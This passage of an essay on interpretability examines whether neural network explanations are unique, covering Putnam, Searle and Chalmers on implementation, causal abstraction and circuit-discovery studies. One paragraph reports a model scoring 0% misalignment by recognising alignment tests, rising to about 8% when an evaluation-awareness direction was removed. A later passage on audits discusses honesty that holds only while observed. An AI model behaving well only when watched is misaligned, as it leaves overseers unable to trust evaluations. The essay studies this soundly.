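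This is a good reply to Putnam, but it helps less with networks. Lewis was confident that some constraint fixes reference, even if nobody could identify it, because he found it incredible that our words have no definite referents. Nobody has comparable grounds to be certain that a direction in a language model has one correct reading. Lewis also accepted that reference can be moderately indeterminate between interpretations that have much in common. The two descriptions of h₁+h₂ fit that pattern better than Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" to refer to cherries.

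### Rocks, walls and separate parts

Putnam extended the problem from words to computations in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the construction using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Because the rock is exposed to changing radiation and gravity, it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes are labeled A, and its states in the other minutes B, the rock passes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. With different labels, it matches any other automaton that takes no input.

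If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the rock no longer implements it, because the rock does not respond in the right way. But Putnam claimed that any system with the right responses implements the automaton, whatever happens inside the system. This claim is more damaging for interpretability, because if it were true, saying that a network runs a particular algorithm would add nothing to a description of its behavior.

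Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), that on the textbook definition of computation the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the program's structure. He thought a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall. But it would not solve what he saw as the deeper problem, that a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only when an observer treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone describes it as a pump. Searle therefore relies mostly on the first step, that internal states have computational meaning only under an interpretation.

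Chalmers rejects Putnam and Searle's strong form of the second step. He first requires counterfactual support, meaning that the physical system must make the right transition from every state that corresponds to a state of the automaton, including states it never enters. Under slightly different conditions the rock would have gone through other states, and nothing ensures that those would have fit the labels. Bishop (2002) defends a weaker result in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argues that over a limited period any open system matches the *trace* of a program, which is the sequence of states the program passes through on one run. Chalmers holds that a trace is not enough, because a videotape of someone's life can also show the right sequence of events, but it could not have responded differently.

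Counterfactual support is easy to achieve. A system with a clock that reliably moves through a series of states and a dial that stays where it is set can provide it for every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, adding a memory that records every input is enough. With a dial and such a memory, a device that always outputs zero would count as running a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

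Chalmers therefore describes the state of a computation as a list of components and requires each component to correspond to a separate physical region. The regions must be able to vary independently, and every combination of their states must lead to the right next combination. For computations of any complexity, this rules out the rock, the wall, the clock with its dial, and the zero-output device with its memory. Some false implementations still pass, but they are absurdly large. In one, each of three components stores the previous contents of all three, so the system triples in size at every step and is about 5×10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thought a better account should exclude these as well, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open.

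The reply defeats the claim that nearly everything computes everything, but it does not establish that each system computes only one thing. Chalmers says that most systems implement several automata. Shagrir argued in 2012 that under the available theories, including Chalmers's, a physically possible system could implement different *complex* automata at once. Campero, Shiller and colleagues wrote in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that it is still debated what makes two physical processes run the same algorithm.

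If the two units in h₁+h₂ are in different places, h₁ and h₂ seem to meet the requirement of separate regions, while u and v do not, because u and v each depend on both units. But adopting this rule would mean discarding some of researchers' best explanations. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on the task with two pairs of symbols. Researchers could not match any grouping of its individual units to the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. They found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, which makes each variable a combination of many units.

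Chalmers conceded that the rule might be too strict, since computers with virtual memory, for instance, move a variable from place to place. He also showed that some such rule is necessary, because without one a computation with many parts is no harder to implement than one with no parts. Researchers have to set a limit somewhere between requiring separate regions and allowing arbitrary mappings. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that without any limit, and under mild assumptions, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

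Interventions do not show where to draw the line between legitimate and contrived mappings. Geiger and colleagues point out that even a contrived mapping can give an experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. Anyone who objects to such a mapping has to appeal to something besides control, such as naturalness or an independent theory of representation. This is the best support for the third step, because the experiments used to test mappings cannot also justify a rule that excludes mappings that pass those tests.

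Some philosophers would start from that independent theory and reject the first step, because they think a state's content comes first and limits which algorithms a system can be said to run. A common proposal is that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can sometimes be wrong. The last condition is a problem for theories that derive content from a state's causal role. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits the network better than one without it, and under that algorithm the state contains no error. An analyst who says the network misrepresents the pair, as seems natural, must already have preferred the simpler and less accurate algorithm, so the choice of mapping comes before content. A theory that derives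 content from something other than causal role could avoid this problem.

### What complete access shows

Quine's linguist could always hope that looking inside the speakers' heads would help. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers often already have this kind of access to neural networks, limited only by how much computation it requires.

Defenders of the metaphysical reading can argue from the h₁+h₂ example, in which every weight is known and every intervention is possible, yet two descriptions still fit. No low-level fact remains unmeasured, so the ambiguity cannot be due to one. If the low-level facts also determine everything about what the network computes, no fact makes one description more correct than the other.

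A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains the distinction from Quine that this view relies on. When two incompatible accounts both fit all possible evidence, the choice between them is merely underdetermined if the facts still make one of them true, and indeterminate if they don't. Quine thought the choice between rival theories in natural science was underdetermined, and the choice between rival accounts of what words denote was indeterminate.

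Someone with complete access to a network can know all the low-level facts without knowing what follows from them. In the same way, someone can know every digit of a large number without knowing its prime factors, although the digits determine them, or have a program's complete machine code without realizing that it plays chess. According to Geiger and colleagues, many authors have argued for decades that unlimited access to the brain would still leave us far from a good explanation of thought. Adolfi and colleagues' results on how hard it is to find circuits suggest that this kind of ignorance will be common with large models.

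So the fact that researchers know every weight and still disagree does not establish the metaphysical reading. Its defenders need to show that the rival descriptions agree on all the low-level facts, including the result of every intervention. A line of algebra shows this for h₁+h₂, but for two proposed explanations of a behavior in a large language model, it would take a proof, because researchers could fail to find a difference that exists.

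The accounts must also be incompatible, meaning that some sentence with a fixed interpretation is true on one and false on the other. "The output has two causes" meets this condition only if "cause" means the same thing in both. If it means "cause among h₁ and h₂" in one and "cause among u and v" in the other, both accounts are true and no fact is missing. Moore reports that Quine considered a similar way to reconcile rival theories, credited to Donald Davidson, which treats their key terms as different words that happen to be spelled alike. A defender of the epistemic reading could accept this for h₁+h₂, but would then have to admit that "how many causes does the output have?" has no answer until someone chooses the variables.

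Weights and activations also don't include how the network was trained or where its inputs came from, and those facts may help determine what its states represent. If they do, two networks with identical weights could represent different things because one was trained on prices and the other on temperatures.

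## The view that explanations need not be unique to be good

A third view is that it often doesn't matter why several explanations can fit the same network, the question that divides the epistemic and metaphysical readings. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic stance, on which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict, control or make decisions about a system. Someone who takes this stance judges explanations by how well they serve a stated purpose, and can accept several at once without deciding whether one of them is the true one. Philosophers call this explanatory pluralism.

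Pluralism is easy to accept when people are asking different questions. If neuroscientists briefly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the disruption that sudden silencing causes downstream. Someone who wants to interrupt the song can correctly say that it depends on the region, while someone asking whether the bird needs the region to sing can correctly answer no.

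Accepting two different answers to the same question is harder, but interventionists, who follow the philosopher James Woodward, have a reason to do it. They hold that we explain an outcome by identifying what makes a difference to it, what would have happened if things had been different, and how we could in principle control it. More than one description of a system can give us all this. Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, argues that computational explanations help cognitive scientists build clear models of causal structure, and that we don't need a metaphysics of computation to understand how.

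Some interpretability researchers now work this way. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda says his team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to work it can check on current models. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not have to show that this direction was the model's only representation of being tested.

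### One circuit as an implementation of another

Geiger and colleagues develop the interventionist view for neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. To decide whether a network implements an algorithm, they begin with a translation, a one-to-one function that describes the network's states in new variables without losing information. They then sort the new variables into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and ignore any left over. If each group's state fixes the value of its variable, and interventions on the groups have the effects that the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a "constructive abstraction" of the translated network. So a network N implements an algorithm A, relative to a class C of permitted translations, if

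A is a constructive abstraction of τ(N) for some τ in C.

Their two circuits for comparing pairs of symbols, described earlier, show how much depends on C. They call the circuits M and M\*. Suppose the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. Each circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. XNOR returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

- M computes B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂) and B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), and outputs XNOR(B₁, B₂).
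- M\* computes D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂). It also computes the finished answer, D₂, in one step from all four inputs, and outputs D₂.

| Shapes | Faces | B₁, B₂ in M | D₁, D₂ in M\* | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

In every row, B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂). Each combination of D₁ and D₂ corresponds to exactly one combination of B₁ and B₂, so this rule is a bijection, and it turns M\* into M.

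To see how interventions translate, suppose the shapes are the same and the faces differ, so both circuits output 0. Setting B₁ to 0 in M changes the output to 1. Setting D₁ to 0 in M\* does not change the output, which depends only on D₂. To get the same effect, an experimenter must also replace the rule for D₂ with one that returns 1 when the faces differ and 0 when they are the same.

Whether M\* implements M therefore depends on C. If C allows no change of variables, M\* does not implement M, because no variable in M\* holds the result for the faces. The translation is B₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂, which is nonlinear because it contains the product D₁D₂, so it is also ruled out if C allows only linear translations. If C includes every bijection, M\* implements M.

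### Why an implementation may not explain

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive answer. As interventionists, they have little objection to a translation that gives an experimenter complete control of M\* in M's terms. The control is also modular, meaning that the experimenter can change one of M's variables without changing the other.

But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. If we wanted to understand only one system, at one moment, on a fixed set of inputs, they think we could hardly ask for more than this kind of control. But we almost always want more. Usually we have seen a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after more training. Tasks are also open-ended. Nobody can list in advance every case that counts as summarizing a text, for example, so a good explanation for these purposes has to generalize.

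Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she is running M and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of A₃ and A₄. If she fails, the state in her head that corresponds to B₂ represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. They expect explanations that describe parts native to how the system works to pass such tests, and consider explanations unlikely to pass when the mapping is foreign to the system.

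The arrows distinguish M from a method that works only for faces, but not from M\*. Once the child treats the arrows as values of A₃ and A₄, both circuits give the right answer because they compute the same function of the four inputs.

Further training could distinguish M from M\*. Suppose the child is trained to stop counting two frowning faces as the same, using only examples in which the shapes match. If she runs M and the training changes her rule for comparing faces, the new rule will also apply when the shapes differ. If she runs M\* and stores D₂ as a table of 16 answers, the training will change only the entries with matching shapes. When she then sees two different shapes and two frowning faces, she will answer "yes" if she runs M and "no" if she runs M\*. These predictions depend on how training alters each circuit, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of further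 learning must account for the learning method. The main experiment they cite in support of their criterion concerns new inputs.

### Predicting a language model's mistakes

That experiment comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025). *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* tested whether variables located inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct could predict when the model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls within a given range. The researchers used a linear method to locate the relevant variables on ordinary prompts. When they then changed the dollar signs to lira signs, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

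Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activation that should carry a variable on the new prompt and pastes it into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. The method rates the model's answer to the new prompt as more likely to be correct when more of the resulting outputs match the algorithm's predictions. Huang and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. With lira, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, and the model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. Across ten altered tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

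It did less well where the researchers knew little about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to algebra, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. The researchers could describe only the multiple-choice format the questions shared, not how the model works out an answer.

This is good evidence that located variables can help predict behavior on new inputs. It is weaker evidence that generalization can be used to choose between rival explanations, because Huang and colleagues mostly compared their variables with confidence scores and activations chosen without regard to mechanism. They did not compare two algorithms such as M and M\*, or a linear mapping with a contrived one.

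Huang and colleagues found that predictive scores generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but this trend stopped once IIA came close to 1. Some representations in early layers gave nearly perfect results when swapped but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two representations have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that predicts better. A representation that is easy to interpret still needs this test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the Google DeepMind team expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but that these classifiers mostly did not.

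### How far generalization narrows the choice

New prompts of the same kind are a weak test of a mapping. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. They used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations and found a candidate that performed well on new prompts.

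They then deleted the two dimensions the mapping used, and the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not use those dimensions to add. Sutter and colleagues think the mapping joins two directions that the model does not connect. One separates sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other shifts the answer by ten. They could also use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten.

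In another model, they found a mapping on which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. This algorithm predicts that the model will follow "the woman" with "are", so the model's behavior immediately rules it out. The carry algorithm is harder to rule out because it gives the right sums. Huang and colleagues' test might expose the mapping behind it, if the variable the mapping picks out has the right value even when the model gets the sum wrong.

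The best circuit for control can also differ from the best one for prediction. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size taken from the same model. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's when they replaced signals from outside the circuit. They also measured how often its answers matched the model's on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better score matched fewer answers. Some reversals are unsurprising because similar probabilities do not guarantee the same answers, but they still make the score alone a poor basis for choosing a circuit to predict answers.

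Even a direct test of generalization may not show which of two explanations is better. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task remains faithful on another. If only one of two circuits is faithful on both variants, it is the better explanation. If both are, the test gives no reason to prefer either. If neither is, the model may be using different mechanisms for the two variants, and each circuit may correctly describe the mechanism for the variant it was found on.

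The two descriptions of h₁+h₂ discussed earlier agree on every input, so no new input can distinguish them. Further training can distinguish them only under some training methods. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and this rule has the same form for the original units as for their sum and difference, apart from a change of scale. Adam, a popular training method, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its rule is simpler in the original units. Researchers could also break ties by preferring the simpler explanation, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) leaves open how to measure simplicity.

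Generalization therefore narrows the set of acceptable explanations but does not always reduce it to one. A pragmatist can accept this, because two explanations that agree about every input and every course of training anyone cares about also agree about everything the pragmatist wants to predict.

### What an audit of goals needs

An auditor who wants to know what a model is trying to do needs a detailed explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an explanation detailed enough for crude interventions may not be detailed enough for guarantees about a model's performance. The auditor also has to worry about cases nobody has tested.

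Suppose a direction is active whenever a model refuses to falsify a record. It might represent that the act is dishonest, or that somebody would notice. If somebody would have noticed in every test, both readings predict the same refusals. Their predictions differ when nobody is checking, the case the auditor cares about most. The auditor can write a prompt in which nobody seems to be checking, but the model may classify that as a test too. Anthropic's researchers dealt with a similar problem by subtracting a direction from the activations. That works only to the extent that the subtracted direction represents being evaluated in the cases that matter, which is again a question about generalization.

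Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find one real pathway to a behavior and miss others, and they see a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees. Potts (2025), who helped develop causal abstraction, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on massive adversarial behavioral testing. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

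An auditor can accept an answer as good enough for the audit's purpose if the remaining explanations agree on what the model would do in the situations it could plausibly face. The auditor can then predict the model's behavior without knowing which explanation is true.

Other purposes need more than prediction. The rival accounts of the always-left agent predict the same moves, but a helper still has to decide which path to clear. The experimenter would already have to know what the agent wants to run the test an interventionist might suggest, which is to correct the agent's decision-making and see where it goes. If the agent wants to go left, there is nothing to correct, and if it wants to go right, the correction is to reverse its choices.

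## Whether several circuits and algorithms fit the same network

Everyone in this debate accepts that more than one explanation can fit a network. How many fit, and how much they differ, is partly an empirical question. Researchers have counted explanations exhaustively in very small networks and searched for them in language models. Some of the explanations they found are duplicates that look different on paper but describe the same computation.

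### Every explanation of a small network

Exclusive-or (XOR) returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each, and they searched it for explanations in two orders.

The circuit-first search ran every subgraph as if it were the whole network and kept the "perfect" ones, which had zero circuit error. It then looked for interpretations of each perfect circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. A neuron can count as an AND gate, for instance, if some cutoff separates its activations on the inputs where AND returns 1 from its activations on the rest. The search worked forward layer by layer, so each gate takes the outputs of earlier gates as inputs.

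The algorithm-first search started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate results. A mapping from those results to neurons was perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1. The search counted only "minimal" mappings, dropping any contained in a larger one.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits in this network, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas. Both fit the network, with 159 perfect minimal mappings in total.

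As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

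Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates a network learned at once rose to four, with no significant change after that. Language models are much wider than these toy networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be larger.

Changes to training did not solve the problem. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400. Several explanations even fit untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. An explanation can therefore pass these tests without describing anything the network has learned, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation is supposed to describe what the network has learned.

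The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the whole network would have at least that many. But the part they enumerated was only three units wide, so this is limited evidence about larger networks.

### Two circuits for one task in a language model

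Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but finding two that perform the same task is enough to show that a circuit isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs in GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges, the connections between components. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges and share 96, compared with about 46 for random sets of the same sizes. Even with all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one every time.

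Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model and support the task independently, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2%, about what guessing would give. An independent second mechanism should still have performed the task, unless it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit or the rest of the model interferes with it.

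Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding by He and colleagues that some models have only one smallest sufficient set of attention heads. Chen and colleagues count edges rather than heads, and they do not look only for the smallest circuit.

Different sets of individual neurons can also explain the same behavior. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* is "Scar", which the model can reach by first identifying the main character, Simba. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from the first step often made the model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons chosen for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model favor the wrong answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could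 each do so alone.

These subsets need not be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total could change the model's output. Separate subsets sufficed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. We would expect this pattern if the subsets were interchangeable contributions to a single sum, but it needs confirmation because Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

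### Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In its main task, a model reads a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and has to supply the word that followed them the first time. Four versions of the task each used words of a different frequency, and a fifth mixed them. The researchers studied five open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted three circuits per version from each model, for a total of 75.

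Judged by their edges, the circuits seemed specialized. Two circuits for the same frequency band had slightly more edges in common than two circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. But several tests found little or no matching difference in what the circuits do:

- Edges found in only one version's circuits achieved nothing on their own. Added to the edges common to all five versions, they raised accuracy on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
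- In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges common to all five recovered much less, between 14% and 67%.
- In the same models, swapping activations between frequency bands made the output follow the source at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as swapping within a band.

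A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results on the first two tests, although one model's circuits did 1.9 percentage points better on their own band.

A test that never finds a difference proves little, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first symbol of the prompt determines whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one. In six of them, disabling attention heads impaired only the copying, and disabling multilayer perceptrons impaired only the recall. The circuit tests separated the two mechanisms in all six. Edges specific to one gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different mechanisms had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same one. (Overlap here is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges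 in either circuit.)

Earlier studies may have missed this pattern because of how they ran their circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, rather than only the selected edges. This can make a very incomplete circuit appear almost complete. For the edges common to all five versions, this looser method raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

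The results are strong evidence that these models do not copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, but weaker evidence for the single mechanism in the paper's title, because a model with two independent mechanisms that each handle every word would also pass the transfer tests. The swaps worked best in later layers, such as the 23rd of 24 in one model, where the activation may already contain the answer, however the model found it. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show whether the models contain several independent pathways.

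They attribute the differences between circuits largely to the search, which removes edges one at a time. When either of two edges would work, a small difference in the data can determine which one the search keeps.

### How much the search method varies

Another popular method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect for each input, averages the estimates over a dataset, and keeps the edges with the largest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran the method on resampled data and found an average overlap of 0.561 between the resulting circuits.

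Changing the method's settings could matter even more. On a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a 10-edge circuit in a version of Llama, and another produced a 28-edge circuit. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the inputs, so circuit error gave almost no reason to prefer either.

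Some of this variation comes from the gradient approximation. But when the researchers computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was still often close to half its mean. They caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since more data or a better estimator might remove some of the instability.

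In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) presented an improved scoring method whose circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's under resampling, and often more so. But circuits still varied with the phrasing of the prompts. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

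Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, a circuit averaged over many templates may not describe how the model handles any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest also running each group's circuits on the other group's sentences before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

### Merging equivalent descriptions

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Write Π for a class of permitted alignment maps, and Π⁻¹(A) for the set of networks that implement interpretation A under some map in Π. The distance between two interpretations is

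d(A₁, A₂) = d_H(Π₁⁻¹(A₁), Π₂⁻¹(A₂)).

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other. Interpretations with the same implementations are at distance zero. If the sets differ but overlap, a network in the overlap has two explanations that are not equivalent, which is the non-identifiability that Méloux and colleagues describe.

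Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use activations to estimate whether two models share an interpretation. They alter parts of one model that don't affect the behavior, then check whether the altered copy resembles the original more than it resembles the second model. If the two models share an interpretation, both outcomes should be equally likely. They tested this on transformers built to recognize permutations, each with one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with the same algorithm scored high, while the average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can show that two models work alike, but it gives no way to choose between two explanations of the same model.

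Their definition helps with the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues list many of the explanations they found for one network with three units per layer, so the duplicates can be merged by hand. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings. Two of them are:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These two formulas are the same except for where the negations are placed, and they map to the same neurons. Any network that implements one also implements the other, provided that the alignment map may exchange 0 and 1. The remaining two formulas form a similar pair. They compute XOR and then check that at least one input is 1, which doesn't change the result. Merging each pair reduces the four formulas to two and their 12 mappings to six.

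The circuit-first search found 59 perfect circuits in this network, with 114,230 interpretations. The researchers list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The cutoffs in the list show that each hidden neuron has three ranges of activation, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. One neuron is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and in between otherwise. It computes "not both" if every activation above −0.003 counts as 1, and "neither" if only those above 0.321 do.

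The 24 interpretations come from six choices of cutoffs, with four ways to name the gates for each. The four ways agree on every input and differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, under some cutoffs the last two hidden neurons always have opposite values, and one of them matches the answer. The output neuron could be copying that neuron or inverting the other.

If interpretations that agree on every input count as one, the 24 reduce to six. But Sun and Toneva's definition would still treat "copy" and "invert" as different, because another network could do one and not the other. An interchange intervention on only one of the two neurons could also distinguish them in this network. The circuit-first search left this ambiguity because it did not use interventions.

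The six choices of cutoffs also differ less than they seem to, because each treats a three-level signal as having two levels. A description with three-valued variables would cover all six, but the search allowed only gates that output 0 or 1.

| Result for this XOR network | As counted | After merging | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with perfect mappings | 4 | 2 | A step that changes nothing |
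| Perfect minimal mappings | 12 | 6 | Which neurons hold the intermediate results |
| Interpretations of one circuit | 24 | 6 | Where the cutoffs lie |
| Perfect circuits | 59 | 59 or fewer | Which neurons and connections are included |

The circuits consist of different neurons and connections, so renaming gates cannot make two of them the same. The search did not exclude circuits with superfluous parts, so some of the 59 may still be duplicates except for those parts.

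Two of the original findings therefore hold in this network: several circuits can do the task, and the same algorithm fits in several places. The evidence for several algorithms is much weaker, because all four successful formulas amount to "at least one, but not both". Interventions ruled out the other 52, including "A without B, or B without A". These results come from one network, and the 24 interpretations belong to only one of its circuits, so the larger counts might shrink by more or less.

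Whether the six remaining mappings are rivals depends on the purpose of the explanation. They are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' standard, but they are one interpretation under Sun and Toneva's definition if Π includes maps to both places.

The choice of Π can make equivalence almost trivial or extremely strict. If an interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs and Π includes every map, any network with the right behavior implements it. If the interpretation is the full circuit and Π contains a single map, only a network with exactly the same weights implements it. Sun and Toneva leave researchers to choose a level of detail between these extremes.

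## How much freedom the mapping from network to algorithm may have

The number of explanations that fit a network depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Most studies allow only rotations of the activations, partly because the standard method for finding a map learns a rotation. If researchers allowed every invertible map, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers would fit.

### Distributed alignment search

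A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons can miss it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a search method for such cases, distributed alignment search (DAS). It has six steps:

1. Choose an algorithm for the task, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each of the algorithm's variables will get.
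2. Start with an invertible function φ that rewrites the layer's activation as a list of the same length in new coordinates. In the original method φ is a rotation. Assign some of the new coordinates to each variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, apply φ to both activations, and replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse function, φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its run from the altered activation.
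5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust φ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

The network with output h₁+h₂ can illustrate a swap. Suppose the new coordinates are u = h₁+h₂ and v = h₁−h₂, and the algorithm's only variable is the total, assigned to u. (A true rotation would divide both by √2, which makes no difference to the swap.) A base of (3, 4) has u = 7 and v = −1, and a source of (5, 9) has u = 14 and v = −4. Putting the source's u into the base gives u = 14 and v = −1. In the original coordinates, this is h₁ = 6.5 and h₂ = 7.5, values that neither unit had in either run. The network's output is then 14, which matches the algorithm's output.

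The researcher has to guess in advance how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later variant that learns this number along with the rotation.

In the first experiments, DAS found perfect alignments for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But Geiger and colleagues could break the representation of entailment down into parts that stood for the individual words, so the perfect alignment did not show that the network had already worked out the relation at that point. The representation of equality did not break down this way.

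### Any algorithm fits if any map will do

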